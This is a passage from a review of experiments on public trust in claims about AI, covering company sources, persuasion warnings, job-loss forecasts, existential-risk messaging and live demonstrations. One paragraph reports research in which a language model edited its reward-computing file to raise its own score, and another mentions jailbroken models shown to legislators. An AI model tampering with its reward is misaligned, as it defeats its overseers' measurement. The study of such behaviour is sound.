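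*Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* describes two further experiments on trans-fat research, with 1,263 and 1,076 participants, that tested whether safeguards could make research with an industry partner seem fairer. The safeguards were an arm's-length agreement to protect the university team from its partners, an independent advisory board, and a promise to publish all data and analyses. An industry partner again made the research seem much less fair. Each safeguard alone restored relatively little of the perceived fairness, and combining them added hardly anything. This fits the earlier study, in which some participants thought the company would find a way to influence the research whoever else took part.

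The first of these experiments may have underestimated the effect of the safeguards, however. Every participant read that critics had complained about conflicts of interest and that the partnership was adopting a procedure to reduce them, but only some read a description of the procedure. The researchers were therefore comparing a specific safeguard with a vague promise of one, which is a smaller difference than between a safeguard and none at all. Even so, an AI company that brings in outside testers or opens its data shouldn't count on the public giving it much credit.

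Disclosing a conflict of interest can even leave people worse informed. Besley and colleagues mention research in which disclosure lowered the quality of experts' advice. The best-known example is a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was high, and they inflated their advice more when the experimenters told participants about this incentive. Participants discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra inflation.

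As an invented example, if the coins are worth $20 and an adviser with a secret incentive suggests $24, a participant who trusts him guesses $4 too high. If disclosure leads the adviser to suggest $28 and the participant subtracts $2, her guess is $6 too high. The adviser may raise his figure because he expects the discount, as companies do in the cheap-talk model. He may also feel that a warned listener can look after herself. Readers in the cheap-talk model correct fully for the exaggeration, but the participants in the experiment did not. An AI company whose commercial interest is obvious could feel similarly free to exaggerate, although having to face the same readers at its next launch should restrain it somewhat.

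### Who delivers the news about AI

Most experiments that vary the source of information about AI have not included a company as a source. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans either no text or one of four short texts. Two described how AI could save energy in buildings, and two warned that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. One version of each message credited scientists and the other credited a news article, with the same figures in both. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

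Participants who read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The hopeful message raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The gloomy message lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from scientists and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The gap between the hopeful and gloomy messages was about 50 points, compared with at most about 2 between the messengers. The messenger also made little difference to people's views on policy. It detectably affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and that many comparisons will often produce one such result by chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference.

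People may still care who is talking about AI, because this experiment compared a scientist with a newspaper, and neither has an obvious stake in whether the public thinks AI is good for the environment. The newspaper was also reporting what scientists had found, so readers had little reason to prefer one source to the other. An AI company claiming that its product saves energy would have been a much better test of perceived publisher bias. The experimenters also planned their sample to detect differences of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect of the source.

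People may be wary of news about AI whoever reports it. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) surveyed 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel for *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. Each participant read three short texts, on language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI, and the other half read about other scientific advances in the same fields. After each text, participants said how far they agreed that they trusted the advance "based on the information provided". Trust was lower for AI by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

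These are large effects, but the texts differed in much more than whether they involved AI. In the dating pair, one group read about people's relationships with chatbots such as Replika, and the other read about the brain chemistry of love. Trusting a finding about oxytocin means believing it, but trusting Replika could mean being willing to confide in it, so some participants who gave Replika a low score may still have believed the text. The experiment therefore can't show how much people doubt reports about AI. It also can't show how the publisher affects trust, because Nikolova and Angrisani didn't vary the source.

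In their analysis of the reasons for the trust gap, fear, excitement, perceived benefit and understanding together statistically accounted for 46% of the gap in language, 64% in dating and about 90% in medicine. Fear was the largest of the four in language. Participants reported these reactions at the same time as their trust, so the analysis can't establish which came first. As with the research on perceived risk, fear may cause distrust rather than result from it.

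### What people want from an AI company

Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied the company, but only as a list of five traits, each with a poor, middling or good value. In February 2024 they showed 600 people in Singapore 40 imaginary AI companies each, and analysed the grades each person gave the last 27, for a total of 16,200 grades. The table shows how much a middling or good value changed a company's grade compared with the poor value of the same trait.

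| Trait | Middling value | Good value |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains selectively how its AI works: +0.87 | Explains fully: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Sees how its technology benefits society: +0.69 | Also acts on customers' feedback: +1.52 |
| Standards | Follows national standards: +0.47 | Follows international standards: +0.62 |
| Training data | Large amount of public data: +0.43 | Small amount of purpose-made data: +0.02 |
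| Reliability | AI copes with some complex settings: +0.12 | AI copes with many complex settings: +0.14 |

A company with the poor value on every trait had an estimated grade of about 2.9, and one with the good value on every trait had about 7.0. Full explanations raised the grade 13 times as much as the best performance did. Reliability, as Prissé and colleagues use the term, is close to what AI companies advertise as capability, and it barely raised trust in these imaginary companies. A company would therefore gain little public trust by proving that its model is powerful, even if everyone accepted the proof.

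The results on transparency are harder to interpret. Of the traits tested in Singapore, it mattered most, yet a promise of open data did little to increase trust in research on trans fats. One likely reason is that the Singapore participants judged dozens of companies in a row that differed only in these traits, which draws attention to the differences, while the Americans in the trans-fat experiments saw a single partnership. The Singapore experiment also included only companies, so openness could make one company more trusted than another and still leave both much less trusted than a university.

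The participants also had no reason to doubt what they read, because the company was imaginary and the experimenters decided whether it fully explained its technology. In real life, people usually hear about a company's openness from the company itself. Someone who thinks the company picks its evidence will probably think its transparency report is selective too.

### Warning people about a chatbot's motives

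Changing a source's name changes more than its perceived motive to mislead, because people also associate companies with expertise and wealth. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) came closer to changing the perceived motive alone. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, participants gave their opinion on a political topic before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to change it. Before the conversation, some of them read a short warning that chatbots "can have motives beyond just providing accurate information" and may present only one side of an issue.

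The warning cut the shift in opinion by 48.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.8% to 59.5%. The absolute effect was small. The warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, on housing policy, and by 3.2 points in the second, which covered 15 political questions. The second result was just short of conventional statistical significance. The paper has not yet gone through peer review.

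Some participants in the second experiment also learned which way the chatbot would argue. That made no detectable difference, with a reduction of 3.5 points, although in theory it helps to know which way a source leans. These participants could probably tell the chatbot's position within a few exchanges even without the warning, whereas a company's motive is less obvious in a system card.

The warning also mentioned that chatbots sometimes make honest mistakes, so it gave people reason to suspect both knowledge bias and reporting bias. The experiment can't show which suspicion made them resist, or whether they resisted only the arguments that deserved it. Some of the chatbot's arguments may have been good, and a participant who became equally suspicious of everything would have discounted those too. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this problem and say future work should look for ways to make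 people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

After the warning, participants' trust in AI as a whole fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. People can apparently become warier of one message without thinking worse of the technology behind it. If the same held for company announcements, telling people about Anthropic's commercial interests might lead them to discount its reports without changing their general view of AI. This extrapolation is a stretch, because the chatbots argued about politics, where reasonable people disagree, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently when the dispute is about facts. Participants were also responding to a chatbot's arguments rather than a company's test results.

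### The missing comparison

No experiment found so far tests the main question directly by randomly attributing the same report of what an AI model can do to a company, a university or a government institute.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the experiment closest to this topic, from April 2026. In it, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post from Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a visible or an invisible risk of AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI company, scientists, the government, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI, and reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading. Zhang released the raw data in June without any results.

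Even a clear result would answer only part of the question, because the posts warned of risks rather than reporting test results, and Chinese readers may see companies and government differently from readers elsewhere. About 106 people saw each source, which gives a comparison between two sources a 95% margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations. Zhang could therefore miss an effect that was quite large by the standards of this research.

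A better test would use real results. Researchers could give some people a report of a success, like Mythos Preview's attack on AISI's simulated company network, and others a report of a failure, like its first attempt on the industrial plant. They would attribute each report to a company, a university, a government institute or nobody, which makes eight versions. If they chose results that all three kinds of organisation had published, they wouldn't have to lie to anyone. They should also avoid telling participants that the study is about sources.

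The experiment includes a report of a failure to separate the two kinds of suspicion. People who think AI companies exaggerate should doubt a company's report of success but readily believe its admission of failure. People who think companies conceal danger should do the reverse. In an evenly divided sample, the two reactions could cancel out, so the company's name would make no difference on average even though nearly everyone had reacted to it. Researchers would therefore need to ask people what they suspect before showing them anything, ideally in a separate survey some days earlier so that the question didn't influence their later answers.

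Experiments that change the source would also have to separate perceived expertise from perceived honesty. A company may know more about its model than a university does, so a reader could trust the company's competence but doubt its honesty, and average belief would not show either effect separately. One remedy is to keep the company the same and change its situation. Half of the people shown the company's report could read that the company was about to raise money from investors, and the other half that it was about to face a hearing on new regulation. Any difference in belief between the two groups would be due to perceived motive, since the company's knowledge of its model would be the same in both cases.

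The experiment would need about 1,570 people per source, or roughly 6,300 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two sources. With that sample, it could reliably detect whether the source's effect differed between the success and failure reports only if the difference was at least about 0.2 standard deviations. Effects on concern would be harder to detect. Suppose naming the company as the source lowered belief by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation drop in belief lowered concern by 0.3. Concern would then fall by 0.06 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 4,400 people per source.

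Participants should say how likely they think the claim is to be true before they answer questions about worry or regulation, so that researchers can see how far an effect extends. Researchers should also ask who published the report, but the main analysis should include participants who answer incorrectly. A company's name may have no effect because people don't notice it, and if they notice some publishers more readily than others, excluding those who missed the publisher would make the groups no longer comparable. A second interview a month later would show whether a sleeper effect had weakened people's doubts.

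## Experiments that tell people what AI can or will do

Most researchers have varied the news about AI rather than its source. Their experiments are relevant to the later steps between reading a claim and acting on it. The texts were mostly forecasts, articles and headlines, not companies' accounts of their own models, so readers usually had less reason to suspect a commercial motive.

### Forecasts of job loss

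Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested whether people react more strongly to a threat from AI when it is closer. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read one of three short texts forecasting job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Transformative AI is a loose term for AI capable enough to reshape the economy. The survey took place in March 2024, according to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from Menon's university, UC Merced. In each text, experts predicted that machines could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on several policies.

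In general, the nearer dates didn't make people more worried about job loss or more supportive of retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three texts and compared them with the control group, they found that people who read one were more concerned about technological unemployment but had the same policy preferences. People's estimates of when automation would arrive moved only slightly earlier, if at all.

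The small change in expected dates limits what the rest of the experiment can show. A participant who reads that experts expect mass job losses in 2026, but gives much the same date as someone who read nothing, probably hasn't accepted the forecast. The policy results therefore show how people respond to being told that automation is imminent, but much less about what they would want if they were convinced of it.

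When Menon and Zhang looked at the texts one at a time, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, which is odd because many of the participants will have retired by then. They suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than the nearer dates. They didn't test this, and UC Merced lists the credibility of expert forecasts among the things their design left out.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Someone who expected automation in 2040 and was persuaded it would come in 2060 should feel relieved. A credible 2060 forecast should raise worry mainly among people who had expected automation later, or never. Menon and Zhang could have checked this by asking participants when they expected automation before they read the text as well as after, and by asking how believable they found it.

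Chance could also explain the result. Suppose that the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text raised it by 0.08. With about 610 people in each group, only the effect of the 2060 text would be statistically significant, but chance could easily produce the gap of 0.05 between the two texts. To show that the distant date worried people more, Menon and Zhang would need a significant difference between the 2060 group and the groups with nearer dates, not just between the 2060 group and the control group.

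### What a null result can rule out

How much the finding of no effect on policy means depends on the size of the sample. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, the smallest difference between two of them that they could reliably detect, in standard deviations, was

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{610} + \frac{1}{610}} \approx 0.16$$

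The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference between two groups typically varies by chance. Comparing the control group with all 1,830 people who read a forecast lowers the detectable difference to 0.13. Adjusting for participant characteristics such as age and education might lower it slightly more.

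A nonsignificant result from Menon and Zhang rules out a large increase in support for regulation, but not a modest one. The 95% margin of error for a comparison of two groups is about 0.11, so they would report an estimate of 0.10 as not significant, although the true effect could be as large as 0.21. A reader who knows only that a difference wasn't significant can rule out an increase of more than about 0.22 between two groups, or about 0.18 in the pooled comparison.

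Effects also shrink from one step to the next. If reading a forecast raised concern by 0.15 standard deviations and, as in the earlier examples, each standard deviation of concern raised policy support by 0.3, support would rise by only 0.045 standard deviations. That is about a third of the smallest effect the pooled comparison could detect. Researchers would need about 7,700 people in each of two groups to detect it reliably. Even the experiment on AI and political conflict by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) had fewer people in total, with 11,418 across three countries. So Menon and Zhang would probably have found more concern and no change in policy preferences even if concern does affect what people want from government.

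People may also worry about AI without connecting it to the policy question they are answering. The plan for *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered trial with 1,500 people, includes checking for this by showing a random half of the participants the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions about labour markets and policy.

### Figures about people's own jobs

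Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, did change policy preferences by giving people information about their own occupations. In March and April 2022 they asked 4,284 American workers and jobseekers, aged 24 to 54, how likely they were to lose their job or fail to find one within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was about 35%. Half of the participants then saw a figure for their occupation next to their own guess, with the difference in red if the figure was higher and green if it was lower. The other half saw no figure. The figure was the average answer that workers in the same occupation had given to the same question in 2020, not a technical forecast.

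Workers who got bad news wanted more redistribution. Golin and Rauh measured this with an index that combined preferred taxes on income and on robots, unemployment benefits, early retirement and a basic income. The index rose by 0.22 standard deviations for every 100 percentage points by which the figure exceeded a worker's guess. Support for government spending on retraining and on income for the poor rose by about the same amount, though this estimate is less certain. Workers whose figure was at least 50 points above their guess wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher than the control group did. Good news had no systematic effect on how much redistribution workers wanted. Bad news made people more interested in joining a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

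The contrast with Menon and Zhang is smaller than it looks. The largest possible gap between the figure and a participant's guess is 100 points, but on average the figure was only 2.4 points above the guess. Seeing a figure, regardless of the gap, raised the redistribution index by about 0.06 standard deviations. Because the average gap was so small, the average total effect was also about 0.06. For someone whose figure was 20 points above her guess, it was about 0.10. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed effects of that size. Golin and Rauh had more participants and combined six answers into one index, which reduces the noise from individual answers. They also had to rely partly on statistical adjustment, because they randomised who saw a figure but not how far it was from each person's guess.

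Personal relevance may still explain some of the difference. Golin and Rauh cite an experiment by Ladreit in which information about the whole economy changed people's view of the overall risk, but not their view of the risk to their own occupation or their policy preferences. Baobao Zhang, Menon's co-author, had earlier published a paper whose title includes "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences", though Golin and Rauh describe her 2019 study of the question as inconclusive about policy. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues observe that workers' fear of losing their jobs follows their own use of AI, which would also fit an explanation based on relevance.

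But the two experiments differed in other ways. Golin and Rauh corrected a number that each participant had just given, which made the correction hard to ignore and the purpose of the study fairly easy to guess. An experiment could isolate relevance by showing everyone the same kind of figure and randomly varying whether it describes the reader's own occupation or the whole workforce. If relevance matters, much of what AI companies publish should have little effect on policy views, since a report that a model can attack a company network isn't relevant to a nurse's job.

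Golin and Rauh also told half of the people who saw a figure that it came from a study by expert economists at Oxford, and the other half that it reflected the opinion of people like them in similar jobs. Both descriptions were partly true, because Oxford economists had analysed the 2020 answers. For every 100 points of bad news, the redistribution index rose by 0.31 standard deviations when the figure was attributed to fellow workers and by 0.14 when it was attributed to experts. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.18). The 95% confidence interval implied by that p-value runs from about −0.08 to 0.42, so the source could have mattered a lot or not at all. Like the scientists and newspapers in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, neither source had an obvious reason to mislead anyone.

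### Extinction, fear and hope

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, as some critics argue. Their three experiments had a total of 10,800 participants, who came from the US and the UK according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than catastrophic risks.

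This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, because concern about immediate harms was high and had plenty of room to fall. But if participants rated each risk separately, as people usually do in such surveys, they could express concern about every risk at once, even though attention and money are limited. A closer test of the critics' argument would make people divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk. The distraction could also happen in institutions rather than in individual minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

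In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger measured how credible readers found the message, which Menon and Zhang did not. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article described only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The first article raised perceived risk the most, but readers found it less credible. After reading it, 9% of people rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% in the control group.

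A message can apparently lose some credibility and still alarm people more than a gentler one. In Roniger's analysis, fear increased perceived risk and lower credibility partly offset that increase, so the article might have raised perceived risk more if readers had trusted it more. That inference is shaky because she didn't assign credibility at random. Readers who already thought AI was harmless may have called the article unconvincing for that reason.

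Roniger also found that all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles weren't statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, she could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so the tone may have mattered more than her results suggest. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the frightening article.

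Roniger's policies dealt directly with the danger that her articles described, which may be why opinions moved. People have many reasons to like or dislike a basic income, and a forecast about AI adds only one more. Fewer people had a settled opinion about a federal AI agency. But Roniger wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have changed opinions. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. In a later comment, she declined to base solid recommendations on this study alone.

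Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which warnings would make people act. They work at a communications agency, a think tank and a foundation that wants to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

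Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, but their method can't establish that because it only ranks messages against each other. A ranking doesn't show whether any of them moves people, so even the lowest-ranked theme could be effective. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines raise concern about catastrophe. Both results could be right, since a person may worry more about extinction after reading about it and still find jobs a better reason to sign a petition.

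The participants also only judged messages, and nobody counted how many of them signed or wrote anything. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Golin and Rauh's participants reacted in nearly the opposite way, wanting higher taxes but not planning to retrain. Perhaps people seldom connect their job with politics unless a survey asks about taxes straight after showing them a frightening number.

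### Before and after, with nothing to compare

Some researchers survey the same people before and after showing them a message, and attribute any change in their answers to the message. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one such study, by Alexia Georgiadis. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands, in which participants read an article or watched a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

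Without a control group, Georgiadis can't say how much of that rise the articles and videos caused. People who answer a question, see a warning and then answer the same question again can easily guess which way the researcher expects them to move. Some may also have changed their answer because they had thought about the question for longer. If half the participants had read an article on an unrelated subject, Georgiadis could have measured how much their answers changed through repetition or reflection, and subtracted that from the change in the other half.

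Her other measure has the additional problem that it doesn't subtract people who ranked AI lower after the message from those who ranked it higher. She asked people to list the most likely causes of human extinction and counted the message as effective for anyone who ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. On average, 40% of participants did so. If 20% of people moved AI up the list and 20% moved it down at random, a useless message would appear to have worked on 20%.

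Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote on the dangers of superhuman AI. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then interviewed him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match before-and-after answers for 89 of them. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

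The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but participants chose from broad ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could jump 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one range. The audience's initial estimate was also unusually high. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their mean estimate was 16.2%.

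The survey shows that these people gave higher estimates when they left than when they arrived, but not why. They had just spent an hour with a speaker who was arguing for a high number. Their answers were anonymous, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this would have reduced the pressure to agree with him, not removed it. The shift was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts did. Perhaps the newcomers had more to learn or held their original opinions more loosely. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity after the event, so people whom the talk had impressed may have decided in hindsight that they had known little.

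The organisers of such a survey could easily add a control group by randomly assigning half of the audience to answer before the talk and half after it. With 90 people in each half, they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.42 standard deviations, so they would probably need to combine results from several talks.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) did include a comparison group. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom 87 got past the reading stage. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading a short passage. Field randomly assigned them either a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI that avoided the subject of existential risk. Opinions moved slightly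 towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant.

The experiment was too small to support Field's interpretation of this result, which is that experts hold stable worldviews that resist new arguments. If the 87 experts split evenly, about 22 read each passage. Even if their earlier answers strongly predicted their later ones (a correlation of 0.8), a comparison of two passages could reliably detect only a shift of at least about half a standard deviation, which is a lot to expect from five minutes of reading.

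The experts' comments are more informative about trust. Asked what was implausible or problematic in the reading, one expert objected that the writer had "extrapolate[d] naively" from a set of data points, and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Both criticised the reasoning, not the writer's motives, which fits Chaiken's finding that highly involved readers respond more to arguments than to who is speaking. However, Field published only a selection of the comments, and the question directed the experts' attention to the content.

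### From belief to policy

The table sorts the results by what the researchers measured. Belief here includes how likely people think a disaster is.

| Measure | Change | Little or no detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Higher perceived existential risk (Roniger); higher estimates of the chance of extinction or disempowerment, but with no control group (Existential Risk Observatory; Kestin and Soares) | Expected date of automation (Menon and Zhang); experts' views about AI (Field) |
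| Concern | More worry about job loss, with all forecasts pooled (Menon and Zhang); more worry about catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi) | Worry about immediate harms after catastrophic headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) |
| Policy preference | More redistribution (Golin and Rauh); more support for an AI agency and a pause (Roniger) | Retraining, basic income and limits on automation (Menon and Zhang) |

Changes in all three rows don't prove that belief leads to concern and concern to policy preferences. An article about catastrophic risk might increase support for an AI agency by convincing readers of the risk, or just by reminding them that AI is lightly regulated. In the second case, even a reader who thought the article exaggerated could come to support the agency.

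Researchers could test whether believing a forecast changes the policies people want by giving everyone the same forecast and making it more believable for a random half, perhaps by adding the evidence behind it. If that half expected automation sooner but wanted the same policies as the others, disbelief would matter less to politics than it seems to. Comparing participants who believed a forecast with those who didn't can't settle the question, because people who readily believe that AI will take their jobs probably worried more, and wanted different policies, before they read anything.

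## Demonstrations and first-hand use

People who watch a model break into a computer, or use one at work, can see what it does, while readers of a forecast or a system card have to decide whether to believe what they read. This is probably why companies, campaigners and government researchers have all put on demonstrations for legislators, though viewers still have to trust the presenter about a good deal. In the most relevant experiment on first-hand use, people who used AI became less worried about it.

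### What a viewer still takes on trust

A demonstration proves that a model can do something at least once, but the audience can't tell how often it succeeds without knowing about the attempts they didn't see. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a recording of one of those three would look the same as a recording of a model that never failed.

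Suppose a viewer wants to tell a model that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 30% of the time. If she watches a single live attempt and it works, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, in favour of the better model. If the presenter can try up to ten times and show her only a success, the worse model will supply one with probability

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

and the better model almost certainly will too. The ratio falls to about 1.03, so the recording says almost nothing about which model she is watching.

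People also generalise badly from the cases they do see. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence otherwise. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw an answer to one question and predicted whether the same respondent would get another right. Their confidence was less clearly related to actual performance for language models than for humans. A legislator who watches a model find a software flaw may therefore assume that it could also plan a whole attack.

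A presenter can also arrange the conditions so that a model misbehaves. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, reported that a language model could tamper with its own reward, the score that its training teaches it to increase. To do this, the model essentially had to edit a file called compute_reward.py to return a larger number. It did so only after the researchers had trained it on a series of increasingly bad behaviours. Even then, it rarely tampered, and when it did, it often told the user.

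A blogger who discusses this case calls such studies "demo papers" because they prove that some bad behaviour is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is. Readers who already expect AI to cause a disaster find them convincing, while others often dismiss the conditions as unrealistic. That criticism is fair, though the blogger also defends the research. Researchers who study dangers that might appear in future systems have to create conditions that don't exist yet. Problems arise when someone shows the result to people who don't know how much preparation it took.

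Even a typical case in a fair set-up needs interpreting. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives tried "jailbroken" AI models, which no longer had their built-in safety limits. One congressman said afterwards that the models had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb, according to a Politico report republished by the House Homeland Security Committee. Few members could have judged whether the answers were correct or went beyond what a determined person could find in a library. They had to rely on the experts in the room, much as readers of a system card rely on the company.

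### Working under an algorithm and with a chatbot

No experiment found so far randomly assigns people to watch a model do something dangerous. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* shows participants one of three videos, but all three are economics lessons. Two explain how technology can replace or assist workers, and the third covers an unrelated theorem. Bottan and Preuss, the Cornell researchers running the study, planned to finish in June 2026, and their registry entry lists no results.

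The best available evidence comes from two experiments in which people dealt with AI themselves. In February 2023, researchers surveyed American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They asked whether predictive algorithms should replace human decision makers in matters such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. Three days later they offered the workers another job and randomly varied three things about it:

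- who had supposedly chosen the worker's task, an algorithm or a named member of staff;
- whether the worker got the task most people would prefer, which paid $3, or a less attractive one that paid $1;
- whether the task involved reading mostly favourable expert comments about AI, mostly unfavourable ones, or comments about fashion.

Four to seven days after the task, the researchers surveyed the workers a third and final time under a different employer's name, and 1,502 completed the survey.

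Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' support for AI in public policy, whether the algorithm had given them the good job or the bad one. The largest main estimate was a rise of 0.010 on the researchers' scale, with a t-statistic of 1.35, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.005 to 0.025. Favourable comments about AI raised support by about 0.044 on the same scale, so the effect of an algorithmic boss was probably at most a little over half as large.

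Of the workers who heard that an algorithm had chosen their task, 73% correctly recalled this in the last survey. This group was less satisfied with their assignment than workers with a human boss, and put less effort into the work, but the experience did not change what they wanted from government. The comments did change opinions. Workers who were sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading about its benefits, and favourable workers became less so after reading about its dangers.

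This comparison doesn't show that reading about AI generally persuades people more than seeing it, because these workers never saw an algorithm do anything. The researchers had assigned the tasks at random, and the workers heard about the algorithm only from their employer. They experienced the consequences of a decision without learning what AI can do. The comments were also closer to the survey questions, since they were about AI's effects on society rather than how tasks are assigned on Mechanical Turk.

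In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts for *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024). They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three office tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a complex text. Participants then answered questions about their jobs, AI and social policy.

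On average, people who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government to limit some uses of it. Participants had watched the model edit an email, so they didn't have to rely on anyone else's word that it could, and the vast majority of users rated it useful. For these people, seeing what the model could do seems to have reduced concern.

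The average effect on fear of job loss was near zero, but this finding is less certain than it appears. Only about a tenth of the control group thought they were likely to lose their job to someone better with technology. With groups of this size, Haslberger and colleagues could reliably detect only changes of about 5 percentage points or more, which is half the control group's level. Among people without a university degree, the share who feared this rose from 6% to 14%, while among graduates it fell slightly. These opposite reactions may have offset each other in the average, but the difference may also be due to chance, since the researchers compared many subgroups.

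ChatGPT users were also more supportive of government help with retraining, and Haslberger and colleagues found borderline effects on support for unemployment benefits and job guarantees. In the abstract of the journal version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) described the result more narrowly, as stronger support for "activating social policy", which helps people find or keep work. They think users expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about people who wouldn't. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that people who had just seen how useful ChatGPT is wanted training in how to use it.

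The participants did harmless tasks with a 2023 model, and everyone in the control group already had an account, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would react to seeing a model break into a network. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that people may feel more at risk as AI improves and companies use it more. In one survey of managers, firms with extensive AI experience were more likely to express concern about AI, but also more likely to oppose regulating it.

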